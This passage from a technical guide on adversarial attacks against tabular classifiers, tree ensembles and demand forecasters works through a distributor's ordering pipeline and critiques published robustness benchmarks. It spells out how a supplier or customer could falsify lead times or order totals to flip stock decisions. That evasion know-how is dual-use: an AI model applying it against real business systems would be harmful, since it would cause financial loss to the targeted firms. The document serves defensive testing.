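*TabularBench*, by the same three researchers, uses CAA as its standard attack and is a sensible starting point for a team testing a classifier. It supplies five datasets with their constraints written out, five types of neural network, and versions of each trained with and without defences. The attacker may move a record by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. The table shows results for TabTransformer, a network that processes categories with the attention mechanism used in language models.

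| Task | Features | Constraints | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 28 | 9 | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Phishing detection | 63 | 14 | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| Botnet detection | 756 | 360 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Malware detection | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

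Clean accuracy does not predict these differences. The phishing and botnet models are similarly accurate on unaltered data, but CAA severely reduces the phishing model's accuracy and does not affect the botnet model's.

The botnet data have by far the most constraints, 360, and these restrict the attacker, who cannot, for instance, reduce the number of connections in a traffic record. The constraints alone cannot explain TabTransformer's result, because TabNet faced the same ones and fell from 96% to zero. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the genetic search for 1,000 generations instead of 100, TabTransformer and STG remained robust, but RLN, which had kept 94% after the shorter search, fell to zero, as did a fifth network, VIME. TabTransformer's 95.3% is therefore better supported than most robust accuracies, though a different search could still find failures.

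All these percentages cover only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans that will default. A model that labelled every web address as phishing would score 100%. TabNet came close to doing so after adversarial training. Its robust accuracy on phishing addresses rose from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its accuracy over all unaltered addresses, including genuine ones, fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. TabTransformer's gain on credit scoring came with a much smaller drop in accuracy over all loans, from 63.3% to 59.0%.

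The distributor could make the same mistake. The supplier attacks cases that do not need an expedited order, and a classifier that never places one would pass every such test even if the distributor ran out of stock. The analysts should report accuracy both on cases that need an expedited order and on cases that do not.

### Adversarial training

To train a classifier adversarially, an engineer adds an attack to the ordinary training loop. For each batch of records, the program attacks the model as it currently stands, usually with PGD because the search has to run thousands of times. It calculates the loss on the altered records with their original labels, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss. The next batch needs fresh attacks, since the weights have changed. In symbols, the engineer looks for weights θ that achieve

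min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where f now depends on θ.

In the distributor's classifier, the effect would mostly appear in the weight on lead time. Suppose training against false quotes of up to three days halves that weight to 0.25 and leaves the case's log-odds at −0.4. Three extra days would then raise the log-odds by 0.375 to −0.025, and the supplier would get no express order. The classifier would also respond half as strongly to a genuine delay. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often suppliers lie and how much running out of stock costs.

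Training can also fail outright. On the credit data, STG's clean accuracy on the attacked class fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's fell from 67.4% to zero because TabNet no longer predicted any defaults. Accuracy over all loans did not reveal TabNet's failure, since it was still 79.9% when about four-fifths of borrowers in the data had repaid.

*TabularBench* also tried adding synthetic records to the training data. Its simplest method, Cutmix, takes half the fields from one record and half from another of the same class. Cutmix gave the best result in seven of 20 combinations of model and dataset, ahead of much more complex generators. No method was consistently best, so a team would have to try several on its own data.

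### Tree ensembles

Much applied work uses tree ensembles instead of neural networks. A decision tree sends a record through a series of yes-or-no questions until the record reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, sum the outputs, with each new tree trained to correct the remaining errors.

Suppose the distributor's classifier were a boosted ensemble of three tiny trees, whose outputs sum to the log-odds:

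- Tree 1: 0.1 if the lead time is above 11.5 days, otherwise −0.2
- Tree 2: 0.1 if the forecast is more than 5 units above its usual level, otherwise −0.1
- Tree 3: 0.3 if the lead time is above 12.5 days, otherwise −0.1

With a lead time of ten days and the usual forecast, the log-odds are again −0.4. They stay at −0.4 for any lead time up to 11.5 days and then jump, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. FGSM and PGD need the slope to choose which way to change the input, so they can't choose a direction here. Estimating the slope with finite differences doesn't help, because lead times of 9.8 and 10.2 days both give −0.4.

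This probably explains why ZOO found no adversarial examples for the CatBoost detector that Silva and colleagues tested. HopSkipJump and A2PM broke the same detector easily, so ZOO's failure was not evidence of robustness. It resembles the gradient masking seen in some neural networks. Label-only attacks work on trees because they search for the point where the decision changes. MOEVA, which can take large steps and keeps the changes that help, also works on trees.

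Attacks transferred from a neural network can work better than direct search. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports attacks on a credit-scoring random forest that had 64.6% clean accuracy on the attacked class. Direct genetic search reduced this to 27.5%, but examples made against the neural network VIME reduced it to 6.5%, so the direct search had missed many failures. On phishing data, direct search worked better, reducing accuracy to 48.3%, compared with 76.3% for the best transfer attack. A tester should run both and count a case as a failure if either succeeds.

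For trees there is also an exact method. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the smallest change that alters the prediction with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method works because an ensemble reacts only to which side of each threshold a value falls on. In the example, let a be 1 if the lead time is above 11.5 days, b be 1 if it is above 12.5 days, and c be 1 if the forecast is more than 5 units above usual. Each variable is otherwise 0. Then

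log-odds = −0.4 + 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.2c, with b ≤ a

The condition b ≤ a holds because a lead time above 12.5 days is also above 11.5. A solver finds the combination that brings the log-odds to zero or more with the least change to the inputs. The supplier cannot change c, so a and b must both be 1, which requires a quoted lead time of thirteen days. If a customer also orders 11 extra units the day before, the forecast rises by 5.5 units, c becomes 1, and a quote of twelve days is enough.

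The same program can show that no attack exists. If the supplier could add at most two days, b would have to be 0, which gives a certified upper bound of −0.1 on the log-odds.

The solver can take a long time on a real ensemble, which may have hundreds of trees and thousands of thresholds. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore offer a faster approximate search that is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. On a handwritten-digit recognition task, they found both random forests and boosted trees extremely easy to evade. They also hardened a boosted model by adding evading examples to the training data in each round of boosting, with no loss of accuracy. Results from this one task are weak evidence of how well the defence would work on business records.

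The distributor does not need a solver, because there are few enough possible attacks to check them all. The supplier has four options. The customer has 16 options for each of three daily totals, which makes 16³, or 4,096, combinations. Together, the supplier and customer have 16,384. A computer can run every combination through the classifier for every case in the test data, and the result is exact whether the model is a weighted sum, a neural network or a forest.

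### Pretrained tabular models

The newest models in applied use are tabular foundation models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Their developers pretrain them on synthetic tables, and the user supplies labelled example rows as context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* used CAA to attack both models, as well as XGBoost, a random forest and several neural networks. The table shows accuracy on the attacked class before and after the attack.

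| Model | Credit scoring | Phishing detection | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The two foundation models are about as vulnerable as XGBoost, and STG is much more robust. A longer search would lower some of these figures. On the phishing data, both foundation models lost more than half their robust accuracy when the genetic search went from 50 generations to 200.

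An attacker who copies one of these models also has to guess the example rows in its context. For TabPFNv2 on credit scoring, attacks made using a copy with the exact example rows reduced robust accuracy to 9.2%. Robust accuracy was 32.6% when the copy used other rows from the same original training data, and 46.0% when it had a tenth of the true context. Keeping the example rows private therefore gives some protection, but even the weakest of these attacks lowered accuracy from about 60% to 46.0%.

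A defender can also use the context to protect the model, by replacing some example rows with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. For TabPFNv2, it raised robust accuracy on credit scoring from 9.0% to 41.2%, compared with 12.0% for adversarial training of the weights.

The gain depended heavily on which attack the defender used to make the new rows. With rows from the gradient stage of CAA alone, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% accuracy on phishing data against that stage, but only 25.9% against the full CAA, hardly more than the 25.2% it had with no defence.

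## Attacks on the forecaster

The attacks on the classifier assumed that an attacker could change the forecast directly, like any other input. In the distributor's pipeline, however, the customer can affect the forecast only through the order table. To measure how much false orders can change the forecast, the analysts have to attack the forecaster itself.

### No threshold to cross

A forecaster outputs a number, or a series of numbers if it predicts several days ahead. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, point out that an attacker targeting a classifier can stop at the smallest input change that crosses the decision boundary. With a forecaster, almost any input change moves the output a little, so the attacker has to decide how large a shift in the forecast is enough.

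Forecasting several steps ahead adds a complication, because many forecasters feed their own predictions back in as inputs. The distributor's forecaster could predict a second day by treating its first forecast as an actual order total. Suppose a customer adds four units to yesterday's total. Today's forecast rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2 units, tomorrow's rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 units, and the next three rise by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 units. The largest effect is on the second day, so a tester who checks only the first day misses it.

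An attacker who does not yet know the true outcome can only measure how far an attack moves the model's own forecast, and that movement can make the forecast more accurate. If the forecast is 100 units and demand turns out to be 110, an attack that raises the forecast to 104 cuts the error from ten units to six. Someone testing on past data knows the actual demand and can push the forecast away from it, which makes the test harsher than anything a real attacker could count on.

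An untargeted attack pushes the forecast away from its original path, and a targeted attack pulls it towards a path that the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues build these targets from the model's own forecast:

target for day τ = a × (forecast for day τ) + c(τ)

The number a stretches or flips the path, and c(τ) adds an amount that can differ from day to day. The table shows four kinds of target applied to a three-day forecast of 100, 104 and 98 units.

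| Target | Setting | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a = 1.1, c = 0 | 110, 114.4, 107.8 |
| Reversal | a = −1, c = 0 | −100, −104, −98 |
| Drift | a = 1, c = 2τ | 102, 108, 104 |
| Local offset | a = 1, c = 10 on the second day only | 100, 114, 98 |

Raw demand cannot be negative, so reversing the sign of its forecast makes no sense. The distributor's analysts could instead reflect the forecast path around its average, so that a predicted rise becomes a predicted fall.

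Feng and colleagues adapted an attack from image classification to push forecasts towards a target chosen by the attacker, minimising the size of the change to the input plus the squared distance between the forecast and the target. They added a term that compares the series by frequency, meaning the strength of their fast and slow cycles. On PatchTST, a widely used forecasting network, their attack brought the forecasts 19% closer to the target on hourly readings from an electricity transformer and 60% closer on weather data, compared with 15% and 42% for projected gradient descent (PGD).

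The target in these tests appears to have been the true future values raised by 10%. An attack that only corrected the forecaster's ordinary errors would also have moved the forecast closer to that target, so the percentages show that an attacker can steer the model but are a poor measure of harm. A target based on the model's own forecast avoids this problem.

### Measuring the change and the damage

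A tester usually limits how far each field in a table row can move. In a time series, the number of altered time steps also matters, since an attacker may be able to falsify one day's figures but not a whole month's. Zhang and colleagues use a perturbation set containing every change that alters at most a share r of the time steps, each by at most ε.

Suppose that ε is four units in the distributor's case and that the attacker can lower daily totals as well as raise them, as someone who intercepts the figures between the portal and the order table could. An attacker who can alter only one figure should choose yesterday's, which moves the forecast by 2.0 units. Altering the figure from the day before that as well moves the forecast by 3.2 units in total. If the attacker can alter all three figures, they lower the oldest one, because its weight is negative, and the total change reaches 4.0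 units.

The damage needs a scale too. Zhang and colleagues use relative error deviation, which for an untargeted attack is

(error under attack − clean error) / clean error

The score for an untargeted attack is the increase in average error divided by the error before the attack, so an attack that raises the error from 10 units to 30 scores 2. Error must be measured against the actual values, because if it were measured against the model's own original forecast, the error before the attack would be zero. The score for a targeted attack is the share of the distance to the target that the forecast has covered. A score of 1 means the forecast has reached the target, and a negative score means it has moved further away.

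A relative score can mislead when the clean error is small. An attack that raises the error from 1 unit to 5 scores 4, while one that raises it from 20 to 60 scores only 2, although the second adds ten times as much error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot the absolute error against the budget. The distributor's analysts would want the error in units, because the classifier receives values in units.

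### Six pretrained forecasters

Zhang and colleagues tested six time-series foundation models. Developers pretrain these models on large collections of series from many fields, and users then apply them to new series without further training. The eight datasets covered subjects including electricity, solar power, road traffic, weather, births and sales. In the main experiments, each model received 128 past values.

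The researchers ran PGD for 300 steps on four of the six models. They could not use it on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which sort values into bins, leaving no usable gradient. They ran SimBA, which needs only the model's outputs, on all six. The table gives the relative error deviation on the datasets where each attack did the least and the most damage.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
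| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.11 |

These scores measure the increase over the clean error, so TimesFM's total error under PGD was about 16 to 50 times its clean error. No other model's error exceeded 3.5 times its clean value under either attack. TimesFM was also among the most accurate models on unaltered data.

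An error of that size would be hard to miss. On the sales data, TimesFM's clean error was 80% of average sales. If the average increase applied to that figure, the attacked error would be about 37 times average sales, and a simple upper limit on forecasts would catch it. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have to cause a much smaller error, and the scores do not show how much damage such an attack would do.

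The perturbations were also larger than the paper's term "minimal" suggests. Each score is an average over 16 budgets, which combine an ε of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with changes to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time steps. At 100%, the attacker alters all 128 past values.

Another difficulty is that the actual size of the permitted change depends on the unit of measurement, because Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input series, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the distributor's daily orders have a standard deviation of 20 units. Their variance is 400, so ε = 0.25 allows a change of 100 units a day. If the analysts counted the same orders in boxes of ten, the standard deviation would be two boxes and the variance four, so the same ε would allow a change of one box, or ten units.

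If the researchers standardised each series first, or meant the standard deviation, the problem disappears and the budgets here run from 5 to 20 units a day. Those budgets are still large, because the upper one lets an attacker shift every past value by as much as an ordinary day's fluctuation. The results for the smallest budget alone would be more informative. A comparison with random noise of the same size would also help, by showing how much of the damage came from the search.

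### Which changes have the most effect

In the targeted tests, PGD moved TimesFM's forecast 58% to 80% of the way to the target when the goal was to scale, flip or tilt the whole forecast. It moved the forecast only 27% to 47% of the way when the goal was to shift a quarter or half of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth over neighbouring values, which makes it hard to change one stretch without changing the rest.

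UniTS scored between −2.5 and −6.2 on the same local targets, so the attack left its forecasts much further from the target than they had started. This is weak evidence that UniTS resists such attacks. An attacker who changes nothing scores zero, so a search that keeps its best result can never score below zero. The negative scores mean that the search overshot and did not return to an earlier, better result. The scores are especially low because a local target is close to the original forecast, which makes the score's denominator small.

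The budget results also suggest that targeted attacks can overshoot. Larger budgets made untargeted attacks more damaging, but targeted attacks stopped improving beyond a certain budget and sometimes ended further from the target. The most effective SimBA variant used wavelets, patterns that can shift a run of neighbouring values together, instead of changing one time step at a time.

The forecasts were most sensitive to the most recent inputs. The researchers ranked the input time steps by gradient size and recorded the top 25 for each series. Steps close to the start of the forecast appeared most often, so their attacks alter the latest values by default when the budget is below 100%. The distributor's forecaster has the same weakness because it gives the most weight to yesterday's total, which is also the figure staff have had the least time to check.

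Longer inputs appeared to make the forecaster more vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 values to 512 and let PGD alter half of them, the forecast error rose more than sevenfold. But the attacker could then alter 256 values instead of 64, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer history from that of a larger budget. A tester could separate them by holding the number of altered values constant.

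Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but TimesFM was an exception, and there was no clear pattern under SimBA. These results give a team little basis for choosing between two sizes of forecaster without testing both.

### One history, many forecasts

Each daily total in the distributor's order table is an input to three successive forecasts. Most published attacks compute the most damaging changes for each forecast's input window separately, without accounting for this overlap.

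With ε = 4 units again, an attacker who wants to raise Thursday's forecast by the full 4.0 units adds four to Wednesday's and Tuesday's totals and subtracts four from Monday's. Raising Friday's forecast by the same amount requires adding four to Thursday's and Wednesday's totals and subtracting four from Tuesday's. Tuesday's total would have to be four units too high for Thursday's forecast and four too low for Friday's. The order table holds only one figure for Tuesday, and anyone who rewrote it every night would leave an obvious trail.

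If each total can have only one false value, the three weights partly cancel. Adding four units on one day raises the first forecast by 2.0 and the second by 1.2 but lowers the third by 0.8, for a net increase of 2.4. An attacker who wants forecasts to stay high therefore does best to add four units every day, which raises each forecast by 2.4. The attacker can gain slightly more at the start and end of the attack, where some totals affect only one or two of the forecasts that matter. Over N days, the highest possible average increase is 2.4 + 1.6/N, or 2.45 for a 30-day month.

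An attacker who wants errors in either direction can do slightly better by raising the totals by four for two days, lowering them by four for the next two, and repeating. The forecasts then move by 4.0, −1.6, −4.0 and 1.6 in turn, or 2.8 units on average, ignoring direction. A test that attacked each window separately would give 4.0 every day, which overstates the effect of a sustained upward shift by about two-thirds.

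The customer cannot lower a total but can add up to 15 units, which is enough to raise one day's forecast by 12 units, as in the earlier example. If the customer keeps adding units, the increase settles at 9 units.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires this consistency, so each time step has a single change shared by all the windows that contain it. To choose that change, the attack adds together the step's gradients from all those windows. It then moves the value in the direction of the sum, keeping the total change within 10% of the original value. It repeats this ten times, carrying over part of the previous direction as momentum.

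In the distributor's case, an attacker who wants higher forecasts would sum the weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The result, 0.6, is positive, so the program raises every total. This is the sustained attack worked out above.

Su and colleagues tested the method on four forecasting networks, each using 96 past values to predict the next 96. The attack, which had full access to the models, raised the squared error on average by 10.9% on electricity-transformer readings, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best of eight other attacks, also making one change per time step, raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%.

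The effect of the consistency condition is clearest for TimesNet, one of the four networks, on the traffic data. When the rival attacks could give the same time step different values in different windows, the strongest raised TimesNet's squared error by 105%. Under the consistency condition, that same attack raised it by only 1.2%, while the consistent attack raised it by 15.5%.

That last figure probably understates what the rival could do. Su and colleagues made its changes consistent by picking one of the conflicting values for each time step at random, when an attacker could at least have averaged them. The 15.5% is a better guide to the damage a consistent attack can do, though a stronger search might find a more damaging one.

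The 10% budget allows a change of ten units on a day with 100 orders but none on a day with no orders. For a spare part that sells only occasionally, it would rule out the most obvious attack, adding a fake order on a day with none. The distributor's analysts would do better to set the limit in units.

Su and colleagues also found that attacks became weaker as the input grew from 48 to 120 values, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues reported. They suggest a longer history gives the model more context and steadies its forecasts. The two findings come from different models, budgets and ranges of length, so both could be correct. The distributor cannot assume a longer history will make its forecaster safer or more vulnerable.

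### Attacks on live data

The consistent attack still relies on information that a live attacker would not have. When the program chooses the change for one time step, it adds up gradients from windows that extend into the future. With 96 inputs and 96 predictions, the last of those windows uses values recorded up to 191 steps later. A tester working with archived data or someone rewriting old records has these values, but a customer deciding today whether to place a false order does not.

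*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for data that arrive continuously. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead, and the attacker has full access to it. Each forecast comes with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. The attack program records recent interval widths and alters the input only when the current interval is among the widest, for example in the top tenth. It alters the input with FGSM or one of two related methods.

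The researchers tested the attack on minute-by-minute readings from one household dataset and from 25 houses in Texas. They report that it "can increase the prediction error up to 2.42×" while acting in fewer than 10% of time steps. The baseline for this figure is the error under another attack, not the clean error. That other attack acted about as often but did not take the intervals into account. The figure covers only the time steps that each attack altered.

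This matters because a wide interval usually means the next value is hard to predict, such as when consumption changes suddenly. The forecaster would probably make larger errors at those moments even without an attack, so some of the 2.42-fold difference may come from choosing difficult moments. The clean error at the same time steps would show how much. *INTARG* describes wide intervals as a sign of high confidence, which reverses the usual meaning and conflicts with its own account of intervals widening in volatile periods.

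The selective attack was also harder to detect. The researchers evaluated a detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With one of the iterative attacks at the smallest budget, the score on the household data fell from 0.434 to 0.248 when the attack became selective. This may be because altered values stand out less when the series is already behaving unusually.

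According to Su and colleagues, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) used PGD to attack two kinds of neural network that forecast wind power, and Jiao and colleagues (2024) added two classifiers to a one-step gradient attack on such forecasts. One classifier selects which input windows to alter, and the other selects whether to push the forecast up or down. An attacker who wants a particular effect on the grid needs to control the direction, because forecasting too much power causes different problems from forecasting too little.

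The rival attack, by Jiao and colleagues, raised TimesNet's squared error by 105% when it could give the same past reading a new value for every forecast, but by 1.2% when it could alter each reading only once. A wind-farm operator reading a similar result should therefore check which kind of change the attack made.

### An attacker limited by an alarm

In practice, the risk of detection often restrains an attacker more than a fixed limit on the size of the change. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) replaces the size limit ε with a detection threshold. The operator runs a detector that calculates a warning score from the incoming data, and sets the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable. The attacker can make any change that keeps the score below the threshold. The attack follows the gradient, as PGD does,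 and stops just before it would set off the alarm.

The forecaster in this study, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of past values and updates it with each new one. The researchers trained it to predict one client's hourly electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84. Its average error on unaltered data was 6.5%.

The study tested two detectors. The first is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the data and rebuilds them. It gives a high warning score when it rebuilds the data badly. The second compares the incoming data with earlier forecasts for the same hours. The table shows the results for 50 test cases after adversarial training against each detector.

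| Detector | False alarms | Size of the attack | Average error without attack | Average error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 to 5 a month | 634 | 46.4 | 224.9 | 0.35 |
| Comparison with forecasts | 2 to 3 a year | 236 | 46.2 | 107.9 | 0.46 |

Anand and Pappas conclude that the autoencoder gives better protection because each unit of attack causes less error. An operator might well prefer the other detector, because the autoencoder let through an attack 2.7 times as large, ended with twice the error, and raised far more false alarms. The total damage an attacker can do before the alarm sounds is more useful to an operator than the damage per unit of attack.

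The study doesn't report the original model's error under attack on these electricity data, so it is difficult to tell how much the adversarial training helped. On three other datasets, using the autoencoder, training reduced the error under attack by 5% for road traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for births. For river flow, however, the clean error fell by even more, from 10.6 to 7.4. The attack added 1.4 to the error before training and 2.8 afterwards, so the model became more accurate without becoming harder to attack.

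Anand and Pappas also describe an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. The attacker scales the whole input window up or down until the forecast should miss by just less than the alarm threshold. This works if a small change in the scale of the inputs changes the forecast roughly in proportion. The attacker has to know the threshold and the true future values, though a real attacker would have to guess the future values.

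On the electricity data, this method caused at least 33% more error than PGD "with a small step size". PGD can fail because its steps are too short, and with a larger step it did about as well as the simpler method. On the river data, PGD apparently reduced the error, from 10.6 without an attack to 8.9. These results are better evidence that PGD was poorly tuned than that the simpler method is unusually powerful. They still suggest that the distributor should try simple scaling alongside PGD, because scaling takes almost no computation.

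If the forecaster is a plain weighted sum, the analysts can calculate the worst case without a search. Anand and Pappas show that if the limit applies to the straight-line length of the change, the worst case is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns inputs into forecasts, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any change. For the distributor's next-day forecast, this is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.62 units of forecast for each unit of change, and for the three-day path it is 0.83. The analysts can use these exact values to check whether their attack software finds the worst case.

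The same analysis shows that the worst possible error of an unstable linear forecaster can grow exponentially with the length of the input or the forecast. A forecaster is unstable if the effect of a single disturbance grows over time instead of fading. The distributor's forecaster is stable, so the effect of one false order had shrunk to 0.2 units by the fifth day.

The distributor could easily compare each day's orders with that day's forecast, but a customer who places false orders every day would partly defeat this check. Suppose the customer adds 15 units a day. On the first day, the gap between orders and forecast is 15 units larger than it would otherwise be. The false orders then enter the forecaster's inputs and raise its forecast by 7.5 units on the second day, 12 on the third and eventually 9 a day. The extra gap therefore falls to 7.5 units, then 3, and settles at 6.

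## From a changed forecast to a changed decision

An attacker who can shift a forecast by four units does not necessarily change what the distributor does. Suppose the distributor also stocks a filter with the same stock-out log-odds of −0.4. The filter's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 units, and its lead time has a standard deviation of five days.

The analysts test the two models separately. In the forecaster test, an attacker who can alter each daily total by up to 4 units can move the forecast by at most 4 units. This is within the analysts' tolerance of 5 units, so the forecaster passes. In the classifier test, the supplier adds one day (0.2 standard deviations) to the lead time. This adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the log-odds, which doesn't change the decision, so the classifier also passes.

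The two changes can arrive in the pipeline on the same day. A forecast shift of 4 units is 0.4 standard deviations and adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the log-odds. Together with the 0.10 from the lead time, this raises the log-odds to 0.02, so the system places an unnecessary expedited order that neither change would trigger alone.

Combining the worst results of two separate tests does not reliably find this failure. Lowering the forecast by 4 units is as large an error as raising it by 4, so the forecaster test might return the downward attack. Combined with the longer lead time, that attack moves the log-odds to −0.62, further from the threshold than before.

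Testing the forecaster and classifier separately can also overstate the risk. A classifier test that lets the forecast move by 4 units every day would show an unnecessary order every day. When the lead time is one day too long, the attacker needs an average forecast shift of at least 3.75 units to keep the decision flipped, but can sustain only 2.4, which leaves the log-odds at −0.11. The supplier could make up the shortfall by adding three days to the lead time instead of one, so the analysts need to search both perturbation sets together.

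### What a wrong decision costs

Let C(a, y) be the decision cost when the distributor takes action a and the outcome is y. Regret is the part of that cost that the best action would have avoided:

regret = C(a(x), y) − C(a\*(y), y)

Here a(x) is the action the pipeline takes on input x, and a\*(y) is the action with the lowest cost given the true outcome y. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) point out in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* that regret is zero when the prediction leads to the same action as the true value would.

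More accurate predictions can therefore lead to worse decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between a route with a known cost and one whose cost depends on conditions. A line that fits the cost data well can misplace the point at which the driver should switch routes, even when a line with a worse fit places it almost exactly.

In other decisions, the cost grows steadily with the error. Suppose the distributor's regular order equals the forecast, each missing unit costs £9 and each surplus unit costs £1. If the forecast would otherwise have been correct, lowering it by 4 units costs £36, while raising it by 4 units costs £4. An increase would have to reach 36 units to cost as much as the 4-unit decrease.

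Which sustained attack is worst also depends on whether the measure is forecast error or cost. Raising the order totals for two days and then lowering them for two moves the forecast by an average of 2.8 units a day, compared with 2.4 for an attack that lowers every total. A search for the largest forecast error would therefore pick the alternating attack. But if the distributor cannot carry stock over to the next day, that attack costs £14 a day, while lowering every total costs £21.60.

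These figures leave out safety stock. With costs of £9 and £1, the distributor should order enough to meet demand nine times in ten. If actual demand is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 units, it should order about 13 units more than the forecast. With that safety stock, shifting the forecast down by 4 units adds only about £1.70 to the expected cost, and shifting it up by 4 adds about £1.20. The stock held for ordinary forecast errors prevents most of the loss from the attack, so a test that omits it overstates the harm.

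The attack objective for the whole pipeline is

max over δ in S of [ C(a(x + δ), y) − C(a(x), y) ]

which is the cost that the attack adds. The same change to the inputs also maximises regret, because the attack does not affect the amount subtracted in either formula. This no longer holds if the attacker can influence the outcome as well, as a supplier does by delivering late to match a false quote. The best possible action may then change too, and the analysts have to recalculate its cost.

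A flipped decision may cost less than the invoiced amount. Suppose an expedited order costs an extra £300 and prevents a stock-out that would cost £600, so the order is worth placing when the probability of a stock-out is above 0.5. At a probability of 0.40, the order prevents an expected loss of £240, so placing it wastes £60 on average. The decisions that are easiest to flip are usually close calls like this one, where the wrong choice adds little to the expected cost.

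That reasoning requires accurate probabilities and a threshold that reflects the costs. If a stock-out really costs £3,000, the threshold should be 0.10. The supplier's false quote then saves the distributor £900 on average by triggering an order that the system should have placed anyway.

### Searching through steps that have no gradient

Thresholds block gradient attacks as tree ensembles do, because the decision cost jumps at the threshold and is flat on either side. Rounding an order to full boxes, many if-then rules, and many solvers (programs that look for the cheapest plan within a set of constraints) have the same effect.

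When a decision depends on a threshold, the tester can attack the score that is compared with it. For the filter, multiplying the slopes at each step gives an input's effect on the log-odds. One extra unit in yesterday's total raises the forecast by 0.5 units, or 0.05 standard deviations, which adds 0.04 to the log-odds. An extra unit two days ago adds 0.024, an extra unit three days ago subtracts 0.016, and an extra day of lead time adds 0.10. The signs show which way to move each input in a combined attack, which the tester then runs through the real pipeline to see whether the decision changes.

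When the step is in the middle of the pipeline, the tester can replace it with a smooth substitute, such as a steep S-shaped curve in place of a threshold. The tester uses the substitute only to guide the search, and checks whether the attack worked by running the real step. Substitutes for solvers come from decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor on how good the resulting decisions are. Liu lists several of these substitutes and PyEPO, a software library that implements many of them.

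For some costs, the worst case can be calculated exactly. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) studies controllers that plan ahead from a forecast, such as one that charges a battery. For controllers with quadratic costs and no other constraints, the added cost is a sum of squared forecast errors, weighted by their importance to the task. Suppose a two-day plan has weights of 9 and 1, and the attacker can change the forecast by a total Euclidean length of 4. Putting the whole change on the first day adds 144 to the cost, splitting it equally adds 80, and putting it all on the second day adds 16.

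In this example, a one-step gradient attack leaves a correct forecast unchanged, because the added cost is at its minimum and its slope is therefore zero. Starting the attack from a small random change avoids this problem.

A tester can also search without gradients. In simulated annealing, the program makes random changes to an attack and keeps those that improve it. It occasionally accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search goes on. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) instead uses a mixed-integer program, the method that gives exact results for tree ensembles, to find the best attack on an electricity-demand forecaster. A tester needs neither method for the filter's pipeline. Each of three totals can take nine whole-number values and the lead time can take two, so the tester can check all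 1,458 combinations.

Solvers can also fail outright. *Beyond NaN* (2022) describes inputs designed to make an optimisation step break down and return a meaningless result. Measuring forecast error would not reveal this failure. The analysts need to know how their system responds, because if it skips the order when the solver returns an error, an attacker can cause a stock-out by crashing the solver.

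### Forecasters trained on decisions

A decision-focused forecaster can be inaccurate wherever accuracy does not affect the decision. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) tested whether this makes such models easier to attack. Farhat compared ten decision-focused methods with a forecaster trained on squared error. The tasks were selecting half-hour periods by electricity price within a fixed capacity (a knapsack problem), choosing a portfolio of assets, and finding the shortest weighted path across a map from a computer game.

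Farhat attacked the models with single FGSM steps of three sizes. One attack aimed to increase prediction error and the other regret. The regret attack used the smooth substitute for regret on which each method had been trained.

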